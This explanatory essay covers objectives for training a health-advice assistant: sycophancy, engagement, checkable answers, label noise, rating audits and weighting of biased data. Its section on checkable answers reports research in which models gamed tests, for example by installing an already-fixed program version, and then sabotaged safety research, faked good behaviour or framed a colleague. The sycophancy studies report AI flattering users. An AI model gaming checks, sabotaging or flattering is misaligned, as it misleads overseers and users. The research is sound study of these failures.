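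In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a flattering AI, a challenging one, and a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. All three had the same instructions on tone. After 500 people had talked to all three without knowing which was which, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one, compared with the one-third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. In a separate experiment, people rated the flattering and neutral AIs about equally for practical advice. A company that trained on such choices would mostly be rewarding its AI for making people feel understood.

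That feeling has value, and a good doctor tries to provide it. But a label collected at the end of a conversation can't record what happens later. In a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, users of the flattering AI found their conversations more helpful than users of the neutral one did. They also reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

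In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared approval with accuracy by giving GPT-5.4-mini different instructions. They tested each version on factual questions while a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the versions and rated it out of five.

| Version | Correct after pressure | Result of the ratings |
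|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 81.9% | Satisfaction 3.76, lower than every other version |
| No special instruction | 59.6% | Satisfaction 4.41, the highest |
| Told to agree and validate | 8.7% | No significant difference from the version with no instruction |

People rated the less accurate of the first two versions higher. Their ratings of the last two did not clearly differ, although accuracy fell by 51 percentage points between them. The comparison is limited because people rated conversations about opinions and never saw the factual test. The accurate version may also have sounded colder, and Naveed and Fain did not separate the effect of tone from that of agreement.

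None of these experiments used medical questions, and people may care more about accuracy when their health is at stake. But flattery has also been a problem outside the laboratory. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users too much. The health company has particular reason to worry about users who arrive with their own diagnosis, because a model can please them just by agreeing.

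### Clicks and ratings

Clicks are the easiest labels to collect, because a product records them anyway. Social media companies have used them for years to decide what to show. In April 2023, for instance, Twitter's ranking program predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and staying on it for two minutes. The usual defence is that people's actions reveal what they want.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this defence on 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table gives the differences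 between the two sets in units of standard deviation, a measure of how much tweets in the newest-first feed typically vary.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
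| Reader wants such tweets, political topics only | −0.18 |

Engagement carried some information about what people wanted, since users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but the relationship reversed for political tweets. A company that checked only the average would have concluded that its labels were weakly but positively related to what users wanted, and would have missed the harm they did on political tweets.

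Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted. The new feed had less anger and hostility, but it favored the reader's own side. It had fewer tweets from the reader's opponents and less hostility towards the reader's side, while hostility towards the opponents stayed about the same. When the researchers added a small rule that broke ties against hostile tweets, the feed had much less hostility without showing readers more of their own side. These re-rankings used only about 20 tweets per person, half of them already chosen for engagement, so a platform with millions to choose from might get different results.

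Engagement would be a poor objective for a health assistant, because a frightened user who keeps asking questions would score higher than one who closes the app and goes straight to hospital. Thumbs-up ratings are better because users give them deliberately, but they still come too early to show whether the advice worked, and only from some users. Someone who followed bad advice and became seriously ill may never return to give a thumbs-down.

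### Answers that a program can check

Some tasks have answers that a program can check. The company could train its assistant on medical exam questions with an answer key, or on drug dose calculations. These labels don't depend on anyone's mood, and they can reward an unwelcome answer as readily as a pleasant one. But an exam key doesn't cover how to tell a patient that a diagnosis is uncertain. A model may also learn to cheat if it can pass the check without doing the task.

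*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes a task in which the model had to fix a fault in a public program and a set of tests checked the repair. In one case, the model installed a later version of the program, where the maintainers had already fixed the fault, and inspected the source. The developers removed such leaks and had a second AI agent look for others, repeating this until the agent could find no successful exploit. This is a useful way to test any automatic check, although it can only find cheats that the second agent can come up with.

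Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models that learn to cheat on tests can also start misbehaving in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, its researchers taught models about ways to cheat, through either invented documents or hints in the instructions, and then rewarded them for passing tests in coding tasks where those cheats worked. The models learned to cheat, and afterwards they also misbehaved in situations unrelated to coding. Some sabotaged safety research, and some faked good behaviour.

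Preventing the cheating and making safety training more varied each reduced the wider misbehaviour. The most reliable method that left the cheating in place was *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The idea is that cheating against instructions teaches a model to break rules in general, so if cheating is allowed, the model learns only a trick for passing tests.

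Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. When the instructions described the cheats, all four learned to use them, but the wider misbehaviour varied a lot. One test puts the model in a trading firm where it can gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. One version of Olmo-7B framed the colleague 65% of the time, but its average rate of misbehaviour across all the tests was 12.8%. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, showed little increase in misbehaviour after training with hints.

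Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so it could pass only by cheating. In runs where it learned to cheat, the model became more likely to misbehave elsewhere. When the researchers added a line such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", the model still cheated but misbehaved elsewhere about as little as models that had never learned to cheat.

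They then tried to give the model the same belief in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as helpful to developers. The model endorsed this view when questioned and defended it in debate, but after learning to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that hadn't seen the documents. A model's stated attitude to a faulty objective is therefore weak evidence of how training on that objective will affect it.

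Giving a model permission to cheat doesn't always work. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from it in their models. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained Qwen-2-7B on solutions that all hard-coded the expected answer. Two of the four permission prompts left the model better than it had been before training. All four prompts did so when only half the solutions were hard-coded. The wording matters, and a developer has to know which cheat to permit, in which case repairing the test is usually better.

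### Why more data leaves some errors in place

Labels can contain random or systematic errors. A user who presses the wrong button makes a random error, and across many users these errors go in both directions and mostly cancel out. If users tend to favour reassuring answers, the error is systematic, and collecting more ratings won't cancel it because it always goes in the same direction.

More data can make the outcome worse. Suppose 60% of users prefer a reassuring answer to one that correctly advises urgent care. If the company goes by the majority of ratings, it will choose the reassuring answer about 85% of the time with 25 ratings and almost every time with 2,500.

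Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, measured how many labels can be wrong before training works less well. They rewarded small language models for matching an answer key in mathematics, science and puzzles about graphs. For a random share of the questions, they replaced the correct answer with the model's most common wrong answer. When up to 30% of the labels were wrong, most models did about as well as with a fully correct key. Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science with 70% of the labels wrong, while Llama models got worse results once half were wrong.

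The company shouldn't rely much on the 70% figure. Rahman and colleagues chose the faulty questions at random, so no simple rule would have earned reward on all of them. But when users like reassurance, reassuring them is such a rule, and a model can learn it. The tolerance for faulty questions also depended on what the model already knew. Qwen had already been trained on a lot of mathematics, and it did worse on the less familiar graph puzzles.

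A rising training score can hide the harm done by wrong labels. In mathematics, Llama's training score rose in nearly the same way however many labels were wrong, because the model was memorising the answers it received. The harm showed up only when the model was tested on questions outside the training set.

### Labels that a model gives itself

A company without an answer key might try training a model without outside labels. One method, *majority voting*, has the model answer each question several times and rewards the answers that match the most common one. Another, *self-certainty*, rewards the model for being confident. Both supply unlimited labels at almost no cost.

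Rewarding a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers can work at first. If the model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, the majority of 15 independent answers will be right about 79% of the time. But if it gets the question right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 21% of the time, and training will push the model further towards its mistake. Training can also lead the model to give the same answer every time, since that is the easiest way to agree. Once it does, every answer earns full reward and the vote can't correct anything.

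Rahman and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions at first under majority voting, then collapsed after 500 training steps as it converged on a single output. Only models with specialised mathematical training improved without collapsing. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting.

After the researchers gave a Llama model more mathematical text and then worked examples that spelled out the reasoning, it improved under majority voting, where the standard version had failed. Examples with the reasoning removed did not have this effect. Such a proxy seems to bring out ability that a model already has, which makes it a risky source of values that the model may lack. An early improvement is also poor evidence that the proxy is safe, since a run that later failed could have passed a test at step 300.

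### Auditing the ratings

The health company can find out what its ratings measure by comparing them with its written standard. Training will push the model toward answers that score well, so the comparison needs to cover those answers as well as ordinary ones.

The company first fits a reward model to the ratings. The assistant then answers 50 user questions once each, as it normally would. It writes 64 answers to each of another 50 questions of the same kind, and the company keeps the answer to each question that the reward model scores highest. Clinicians grade the resulting 100 answers against the written standard, in mixed order and without seeing the scores. This uses up the clinicians' 100 grades, but the company can reuse them later to estimate how much the ratings are worth.

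Suppose 5 of the 50 ordinary answers would probably please users but fail the standard, as would 15 of the 50 top-scoring answers. The rate of disagreement has risen from 10% to 30%. With samples this small, the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 35 percentage points, but a rise is probably real, and it suggests that training harder on the ratings would produce more bad answers. Even if the count were 5 in both groups, the company could have missed a true rise of about ten percentage points.

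The clinicians then read every disagreement and record its cause. They should include cases where users would dislike an answer that meets the standard.

| Cause | Example | Would more ratings help? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | A satisfied user presses thumbs-down | Yes | Collect more ratings |
| Missing knowledge | A user likes a reassuring answer before learning that it was wrong | No | Ask again after the user has seen a doctor |
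| Rewarding something else | An answer earns approval by agreeing with the user's own diagnosis | No | Compare answers that differ only in whether they agree |
| Unrepresentative raters | Mostly young, healthy users leave ratings | Only from the missing groups | Invite ratings from older and sicker users |
| Fault in the standard | Users dislike a needless referral that the standard requires | No | Revise the standard |

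The last row is easy to skip because the ratings are judged against the written standard. If several users object to the same kind of answer, the clinicians should consider whether the users are right. Otherwise, they would count a mistake in the standard as a fault in the ratings.

The company should also group the disagreements by topic, since ratings that work for questions about diet may fail for chest pain, much as engagement failed for political tweets. Fifty answers will contain few emergencies, so the company may need to add extra ones and leave them out of the overall rate.

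Even the best of 64 answers may not show the behavior that training will produce. The models in the *Countdown-Code* experiment almost never cheated when their reward training began, so an audit at that point would have looked fine. The company can run a short trial of the training, repeat the audit on the results, and audit again as training continues.

The same audit can help the company choose between two sources of labels. Suppose immediate ratings agree with the clinicians on 90% of ordinary answers but only 70% of top-scoring ones, while ratings collected after a doctor's visit agree on about 85% of both. The later ratings are probably the better objective because training will move the assistant towards the highest-scoring answers, although the immediate ratings do better on the answers it gives today.

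## Working out how much the abundant data is worth

After the audit, the company knows roughly how often its ratings disagree with its clinicians, but it still has to decide how far to rely on the ratings. If the task is to estimate one number, such as the average quality of the assistant's answers, an exact formula gives the answer. The result depends mostly on the size of the ratings' systematic error, so having ten million ratings instead of one million hardly changes it.

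### The best weight for a biased source

Suppose clinicians grade a random sample of $n$ answers, and the grades vary around their true average with variance $s^2$. The average grade in the sample then has an expected squared error of $s^2/n$. The company also has $N$ ratings, converted to the clinicians' scale, with variance $t^2$. They are too high by $b$ points on average, and collecting more ratings does not change this *bias*. The average rating therefore has an expected squared error of $b^2 + t^2/N$.

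The company combines the two averages, with weight $w$ on the ratings and $1-w$ on the grades. If their errors are independent, the combined estimate has an expected squared error of

$$(1-w)^2\,\frac{s^2}{n} + w^2\left(b^2+\frac{t^2}{N}\right)$$

Raising $w$ from zero shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The total is lowest where its derivative is zero, which gives

$$w = \frac{s^2/n}{s^2/n + b^2 + t^2/N}$$

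In the running example, let $s = 1$ and $n = 100$, and let $N$ be so large that $t^2/N$ is negligible. The grades alone have a squared error of 0.010.

| Bias of the ratings | Best weight on the ratings | Squared error | Extra grades that would help as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.008 | 25 |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.002 | 400 |

The last column shows how many grades the ratings are worth, which is $s^2/(b^2+t^2/N)$. As $N$ grows, this approaches a limit of $s^2/b^2$. With a bias of 0.2 and $t = 1$, the first thousand ratings are worth about 24 grades, and the next million add less than one. Halving the bias would quadruple the limit, which is another reason to prefer ratings collected after a doctor's visit. The weight here is for averaging two estimates, and the right weight for a term in a training loss has to be worked out separately.

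The same formula appears in *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation* (Zhang, Ham and Jasin, 2026), which studies companies that keep archives of old product experiments. Each old experiment tested something slightly different from the new one, so its result is a biased estimate of the new effect. The paper proves that adding data from even one badly biased experiment lowers the error, provided the company knows the bias and uses the best weight.

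Zhang and colleagues also consider several biased sources at once. If one set of ratings is 0.2 too high and another is 0.2 too low, an equal mixture has no bias. But ten sources that are all 0.2 too high are together worth 25 grades, the same as one. Cancelling biases is risky when the company has to estimate them, because the weights then fit the errors in those estimates. They therefore propose a version that limits how much the weights can vary between sources.

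### Estimating the bias

The company doesn't know the bias, but it can estimate it by subtracting the clinicians' average grade from the average rating. With 100 grades, the clinicians' average has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 0.1, so the estimated bias is at least that uncertain. Suppose the company knew that the true bias was either 0.05 or 0.2, and chose whichever was closer to its estimate. It would choose wrongly about 23% of the time, and would need about 680 grades to cut this to 2.5%.

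Estimating the bias this way is generally at least as hard as estimating the original quantity, as Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*. When the goal is to estimate a single number, no method of combining the two sources can beat the trusted labels alone at every possible bias. One simple method substitutes the observed difference for $b$ in the weight formula. The table gives the resulting squared error in the health example, assuming normally distributed errors.

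| True bias | Grades alone | Best weight, bias known | Weight based on the estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| 0.20 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 0.30 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.012 |

With a bias of 0.2 points, the company would do better to ignore the ratings than to use them with an estimated weight. A bias of 2 points would do little harm, because the company would see it at once and give the ratings almost no weight. Biases cause trouble when they are large enough to distort the result but too small to detect reliably with 100 grades.

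However, Oberst and colleagues prove that if the two estimates are independent and their variances are known, this method's squared error is at most 2.25 times that of the trusted labels alone, no matter how large the bias is. In the health example, the worst case is about 1.25 times.

The company could also fix the ratings' weight in advance. A weight of 0.2 lowers the error whenever the bias is below 0.3, while a weight of 0.8 does so only when the bias is below about 0.12. If the company chose 0.8 and the bias was 0.2, the squared error would be 0.026, more than two and a half times the error from the grades alone. If it chose 0.2 and the bias was 0.05, it would still cut the error to 0.0065. If the company is unsure of the bias, it is therefore safer to give the ratings too little weight than too much.

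When the bias may be large, Zhang and colleagues suggest using a fixed weight only if a statistical test first shows that the bias is small. With a hundred grades, the margin of error on the bias is about 0.2, so the test could show that the bias is below 0.3, which would justify a weight of 0.2, but never that it is below 0.12.

### Scoring the same answers both ways

The company can measure the bias more precisely if it has both kinds of score for the same answers. Few answers will have several user ratings, so it can use the reward model's forecast of the rating instead. A hard question tends to lower both the forecast and the clinician's grade, and subtracting one from the other removes this shared variation. If the correlation between forecasts and grades is $\rho$, the variance of the difference is

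$$s^2 + t^2 - 2\rho s t$$

With $s = t = 1$ and a correlation of 0.8, this comes to 0.4, so the standard error of the bias falls from 0.1 to 0.063. The company would then confuse a bias of 0.05 with one of 0.2 about 12% of the time instead of 23%. At a correlation of 0.5, the company gains nothing, and below 0.5 it does better with the simple difference between the two averages.

Once the company has estimated the bias from matched scores, it can subtract the bias instead of averaging it in. This is the idea behind *prediction-powered inference*, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. It takes the average forecast over the many ungraded answers and subtracts the average amount by which the forecasts exceeded the grades:

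$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{ungraded}} f \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{graded}} (f - Y)$$

$f$ is the forecast for an answer and $Y$ is the clinician's grade. Suppose the forecasts average 3.6 out of 5 over a million ungraded answers. On the 100 graded answers, the forecasts average 3.7 and the grades 3.4, so the forecasts are 0.3 too high on average. Subtracting 0.3 from 3.6 gives a corrected estimate of 3.3. This is lower than the clinicians' average because the forecasts suggest that the 100 graded answers were slightly better than usual.

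This method works even when the bias is large. If every forecast were exactly one point too high, the correction would remove the error completely, whereas a million forecasts would be worth one grade in the weighted average. The method depends on how well the forecasts separate better answers from worse ones. Users who prefer reassurance to a correct warning weaken that separation, because they raise the scores of some bad answers and lower those of some good ones.

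If the forecasts are poor, the plain method can give a noisier estimate than the grades alone. A tuned version therefore multiplies every forecast by a number $\lambda$, which can be set below 1 to discount the forecasts or to 0 to ignore them. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that for any $\lambda$ fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average even if the forecasts are biased. With the best $\lambda$ and very many forecasts, the squared error is $(1-\rho^2)\,s^2/n$. The next table shows how many grades alone would be as informative as the company's 100 grades plus its forecasts, again with $s = t = 1$.

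| Correlation between forecasts and grades | Plain method | With the best $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 63 | 104 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 133 |
| 0.8 | 250 | 278 |
| 0.9 | 500 | 526 |

The company can use the same arithmetic to decide how many grades to commission. To estimate the average quality to within 0.1 points with 95% confidence, it would need about 384 grades without forecasts, or about 138 with forecasts that have a 0.8 correlation with the grades. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for this planning. It warns that people who count forecasts as trusted labels collect too few real labels.

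### Conditions for using the correction

The best $\lambda$ depends on the correlation, which the company has to estimate from its few grades. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) account for the error in that estimate in *No Free Lunch*. They show that for normally distributed scores, the tuned method beats the trusted labels alone only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of grades. With 100 grades, the threshold is 0.10, which decent forecasts should easily exceed. But if only ten of the graded answers concern emergencies and the company wants a separate estimate for those, the threshold rises to 0.35.

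The reported margin of error can also be too small. The common version of the method uses the same labels to choose $\lambda$ and to compute the estimate. The usual formula gives a narrower interval than the labels alone would, even when the estimate is worse. Mani and colleagues tested this on protein-structure predictions that had a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels. With 20 labels, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals based on the labels alone. Choosing $\lambda$ on one half of the labels, applying it to the other half, and then swapping the halves largely solved this problem, but the correlation has to be somewhat higher before this version helps (0.14 with 100 labels).

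The forecasts must also come from a model that wasn't trained on the grades used for the correction, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains. If the company trained its reward model on the 100 grades, the forecasts would be more accurate on those answers than on the rest, and the correction would be too small. The company has to hold some grades back from training or use a model trained only on ratings.

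Finally, the basic method assumes that the graded and ungraded answers are random samples from the same source. This affects the audit in the previous section, where the clinicians graded 50 ordinary answers and 50 that each had the highest reward-model score out of 64. Only the first 50 can correct an estimate for ordinary answers, so the standard error of the grades rises from 0.10 to 0.14. The other 50 can correct an estimate for top-scoring answers.

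### When ratings can help train a policy

Training an assistant is harder than estimating an average, because the assistant needs a good answer to every kind of question. In the ICML paper *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, Zhu, De Souza and colleagues (2025) study when plentiful comparisons from a proxy can reduce the number needed from experts. *Sample complexity* is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy.

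In their main example, two patients, both students in their twenties, see a student doctor and an experienced doctor about morning headaches. The student doctor blames stress and prescribes painkillers to both. The experienced doctor knows that a headache after lying down can be a sign of a tumour, and orders a blood test for both. The student doctor's advice is wrong, but it correctly groups the two patients together, so this grouping no longer has to be learned from the experts' data.

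The paper's conditions compare two policies, one that follows the proxy's preferences and one that follows the expert's. A policy's *response* to a question here means the full set of probabilities it gives to possible answers. The 2024 version of the paper by Zhu and colleagues has four conditions:

- The proxy responds identically to two questions exactly when the expert does. The student doctor sorts patients into the same groups as the experienced one.
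- The proxy gives every response the expert gives, though perhaps to the wrong questions. The student doctor knows all the right treatments but not always who needs them.
- A short list of numbers is enough to specify any of these responses, because sensible medical advice is a tiny part of all possible text.
- If the proxy responds to two questions in nearly the same way, the expert's responses to them can't be very different. The student doctor's doses may be wrong, but they are in the right range.

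If these conditions hold, the expert's policy differs from the proxy's only by a small *adapter*, a function that converts one short list of numbers into another. The company therefore first trains a model on the plentiful ratings. One part of the model turns a question into a short list of numbers, and another turns the list into an answer. The company then freezes both parts, inserts the adapter between them and trains only the adapter on the clinicians' comparisons. If it pooled the two datasets instead, the ratings would outweigh the clinicians' data and the resulting policy would be close to the proxy's.

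The theoretical guarantee is that the number of expert comparisons depends on $D$, the length of the short list. Learning from experts alone depends instead on the length of a general-purpose description of the question, which Zhu and colleagues take to be much larger. The difference could be enormous, because the bound contains a factor of the form

$$\left(\frac{C\sqrt{D}}{\varepsilon}\right)^{D}$$

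where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error and $C$ is a constant. If $C/\varepsilon$ were 10, this factor would be 200 for a list of two numbers and $10^{15}$ for a list of ten.

With one number in the list, a permitted error of 0.1 and all the unknown constants set to 1, the guarantee's formula gives about 660,000 expert comparisons, so it doesn't show that 100 clinician judgements are enough. This is a worst-case bound, and the true requirement may be far lower. But the figure for learning without ratings is also a worst-case bound, so the difference between the two doesn't prove how many comparisons the ratings save. The proof also assumes that the first stage has already found the right components, which is only reasonable with a very large number of ratings.

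### Checking the conditions

Zhu and colleagues find their conditions plausible when the proxy raters are student doctors, but not when the raters are crowd workers without medical training. The health company's users are more like the crowd workers. Many would prefer a reassuring answer whether their chest pain came after a spicy meal or spread down the left arm. A policy trained on their ratings might respond identically in both cases, which breaks the first condition. The adapter would then receive the same numbers for both patients, so it couldn't send only one of them to hospital, however many grades the clinicians supplied.

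To look for such failures, the company could collect 50 pairs of questions that the ratings-trained policy treats alike and ask clinicians whether each pair should get the same answer. One clear "no" about an emergency would be enough reason not to freeze that part of the model. If all 50 pairs passed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%. The fourth condition is even harder to check because it allows any fixed limit on how much the expert's responses may differ. Some limit will fit any finite set of examples unless the policy treats two of the questions exactly alike.

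In their conference slides, Zhu and colleagues merge the first and fourth conditions into a slightly weaker one, which lets the proxy distinguish questions that the expert treats alike. They also give a toy example that meets all the conditions, in which the proxy's preferences are a flattened version of the expert's. If the expert gives three answers probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, the proxy gives them about 44%, 31% and 25%. This proxy is less decisive than the expert but never prefers a worse answer, so it is a much easier case than a proxy based on users who like false reassurance. The 2024 version of the paper had no experiments.

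The conditions are probably most useful for deciding whom to ask. Nursing students would cost more than app users, but they are more likely to notice the arm pain, and a few clinicians could correct their mistakes more easily.

### How training changes the bias

The weight and correction calculations apply to a fixed set of answers, but training changes which answers the assistant gives and favours those the reward model scores too highly. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats the policy as an adversary that finds the reward model's largest errors. Its remedy is to collect human judgements of that policy's outputs, add them to the data, retrain the reward model and repeat.

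Merely selecting answers can have the same effect. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which one reward model stood in for true quality and others learned from its preferences. The researchers then used these proxies to choose among increasing numbers of answers. True quality sometimes rose and then fell, and sometimes fell from the start. The problem was worse when the proxy had learned from less data or noisier labels.

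If the ratings have a bias of 0.05 on the answers the assistant gives today, they are worth 400 grades and should get a weight of 0.8. If training then makes pleasing but inadequate answers more common and the bias rises to 0.2, the ratings are worth only 25 grades. A company that kept the old weight would overestimate the assistant's quality by 0.16 points on average, even with 100 fresh grades. The company can't detect the change from the old grades, which are for answers given before training, so it should recalculate the weight each time it repeats the audit.

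## Adding the two objectives with weights

To train the assistant on both objectives, and not just estimate its quality, the company can score each answer on the written standard and on the ratings, then reward a weighted sum of the two scores. Suppose that an LLM judge applies the written standard to any answer $y$ and gives it a score $W(y)$, while the reward model forecasts its rating, $D(y)$. With a weight $w$ on the ratings, the combined reward is

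$$R(y) = (1-w)\,\frac{W(y)-\mu_W}{\sigma_W} + w\,\frac{D(y)-\mu_D}{\sigma_D}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of each score over some fixed set of answers. If the objectives are losses, the company minimises a weighted sum of losses instead.

### Choosing the weight

Dividing each score by its standard deviation puts the two on a common scale. Suppose the written score has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the rating score has a standard deviation of 1.0. If the company adds the raw scores, an answer that beats its rival by 0.3 on the written score but does 1.0 worse on the rating score loses by 0.7. After rescaling, the same answer is 3 units better on the written score and 1 unit worse on the rating score, so it wins by 2. Adding the raw scores is equivalent to giving the rating score 91% of the weight after rescaling.

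The company should calculate the standard deviations once, from answers the assistant gave before training. If an answer scores 0 on the standard when it misses an emergency and 1 otherwise, and 1% of answers miss one, the standard deviation is about 0.1 and the penalty for a miss is 10 units. If training cut misses to one in 10,000 answers and the company then recalculated the standard deviation, the penalty would rise to 100 units, although nobody had decided to change it.

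The next step is to train a version of the assistant at each of several weights and measure both scores on questions kept out of training. The results might look like this, in standard deviations gained over the starting assistant:

| Weight on ratings | Written score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | +0.10 |
| 0.2 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
| 0.4 | +0.48 | +0.65 |
| 0.6 | +0.33 | +0.80 |
| 0.8 | +0.08 | +0.90 |
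| 1 | −0.35 | +0.93 |

The version trained only on the standard does worse on both scores than the version at 0.2, so the company can discard it. Such cases occur in practice when one source has little data. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained translation models on 41 million English–French examples and 610,000 English–Romanian ones. On new text, a split near 30–70 was best for both languages. They attribute this mainly to reduced overfitting on the scarce Romanian data.

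The other five versions form a trade-off curve, on which any gain in one score costs something in the other. Moving from 0.2 to 0.4 gains 0.25 on the ratings for 0.12 on the standard, while moving from 0.8 to 1 gains only 0.03 for 0.43. The combined reward can't settle which version is best, because its weight is the thing in question. (If the curve bends inwards, no weight will select the compromises in the bend, which is one reason to make one objective a limit on the other.)

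Clinicians could compare two of the finalists directly by grading both on the same 50 questions, which would take 100 more grades. If grades have a standard deviation of 1 and the two grades for each question have a correlation of 0.5, a difference in average grade of less than about 0.3 could be chance. If the difference is that small, the company should probably choose the version with less weight on the ratings, because it doesn't know how biased the ratings are.

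A sweep like this takes six training runs. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) found that the best weights for image tasks stayed fairly constant as models became deeper and wider, so a company can do most of the search on a small model. It should also try several learning rates (the size of each training step) at each weight. In the translation experiments, choosing a different set of three learning rates changed the results six to seven times as much as rerunning the same settings with different random numbers.

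### How much each term affects training

The size of a loss is a poor guide to its influence on training. Adding 100 to a loss doesn't affect training, because training follows the *gradient*, which is how fast the loss changes as each of the model's internal numbers changes.

*D2ML* (2026), a paper on screening molecules as possible drugs, measured loss and gradient sizes in a model trained on three equally weighted losses. One loss made up 82.2% of the total but only 14.5% of the summed gradient sizes in the part of the model that all three shared. The researchers also tried the common remedy of weighting each loss by the inverse of its recent size. This cut the largest loss's share of the total to 33.8%, but it must also have reduced that loss's relative influence, which was already small.

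The imbalance can be extreme. *Chain-of-Look Spatial Reasoning for Dense Surgical Instrument Counting* (2026) describes an image model in which the two auxiliary losses had gradients 1,000 to 4,000 times weaker than the main loss, so they had almost no effect on training. Raising their weights from 1 to 10 and 100 increased their share of the gradient from 0.09% to only 0.56%. A designer who saw a weight of 100 might reasonably have assumed that the term dominated.

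### When a step helps one objective and hurts the other

Two gradients conflict when following one makes the other objective worse. For example, a model might have only two internal numbers, $a$ and $b$. Each unit of $a$ adds 1 to the written score and subtracts 1.5 from the rating score. Each unit of $b$ adds 2 to the rating score and doesn't affect the written score. Adding the two gradients gives a step that lowers $a$ by 0.5 and raises $b$ by 2, so the rating score rises by 4.75 and the written score falls by 0.5. Raising $a$ by 1 and $b$ by 2 would have improved both, adding 2.5 to the rating score and 1 to the written score.

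One remedy, gradient projection, finds this better step by removing the part of the ratings' gradient that opposes the written objective's gradient. *NeuronGuard* (2026) uses it when fine-tuning language models on users' data while trying to keep them safe, because the fine-tuning and safety gradients conflicted in a large fraction of training steps. It picks at random which gradient to correct, so neither objective has lasting priority. In the example above, correcting the written objective's gradient instead would lower the written score by 0.86, so a company that wants to protect its standard should always correct the ratings' gradient.

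Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, adapt a method that starts from the weighted gradient and shifts it to help whichever objective would gain least. They argue that with language models the shift can go too far towards the objective the designer cares less about, so they cap each objective's share of the correction at its assigned weight. On summarisation and safety tasks, the capped method gave better trade-offs than the existing methods they compared it with.

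An objective can also get worse when the gradients don't strongly conflict. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, give a condition that the company can check by scoring a batch of answers. For a small enough training step, the written score rises if it has a positive covariance with the combined reward and falls if the covariance is negative. If both scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$ across possible answers to the same question, the covariance is

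$$(1-w) + w\rho$$

With a correlation of −0.2, the written score rises as long as the ratings have less than 83% of the weight. With a correlation of −0.5, the limit falls to 67%. Training changes which answers the assistant gives, which may change the correlation, so a company that gives the ratings 75% of the weight could see its written score improve at first and then decline. Adding the raw scores in the earlier example, which gave the ratings 91% of the weight, would lower the written score in both cases.

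### Fixed weights or adaptive ones

Researchers have proposed many algorithms that adjust the weights or gradients during training. Xin and colleagues tested several of them on translation and image tasks, and found that the algorithms achieved only trade-offs that a sweep of fixed weights also achieved. In most runs the adaptive weights barely changed. Computing a separate gradient for each task also slowed training from about 12 steps a second to 5, and using the same computing power to train a larger model improved performance on both tasks. Xin and colleagues attribute some of the gains reported in earlier papers to poorly tuned baselines.

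*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) tested a plain sum of the losses, without tuning the weights. Combined with standard techniques against overfitting and instability, the sum matched or beat the complex multi-task algorithms in both supervised and reinforcement learning.

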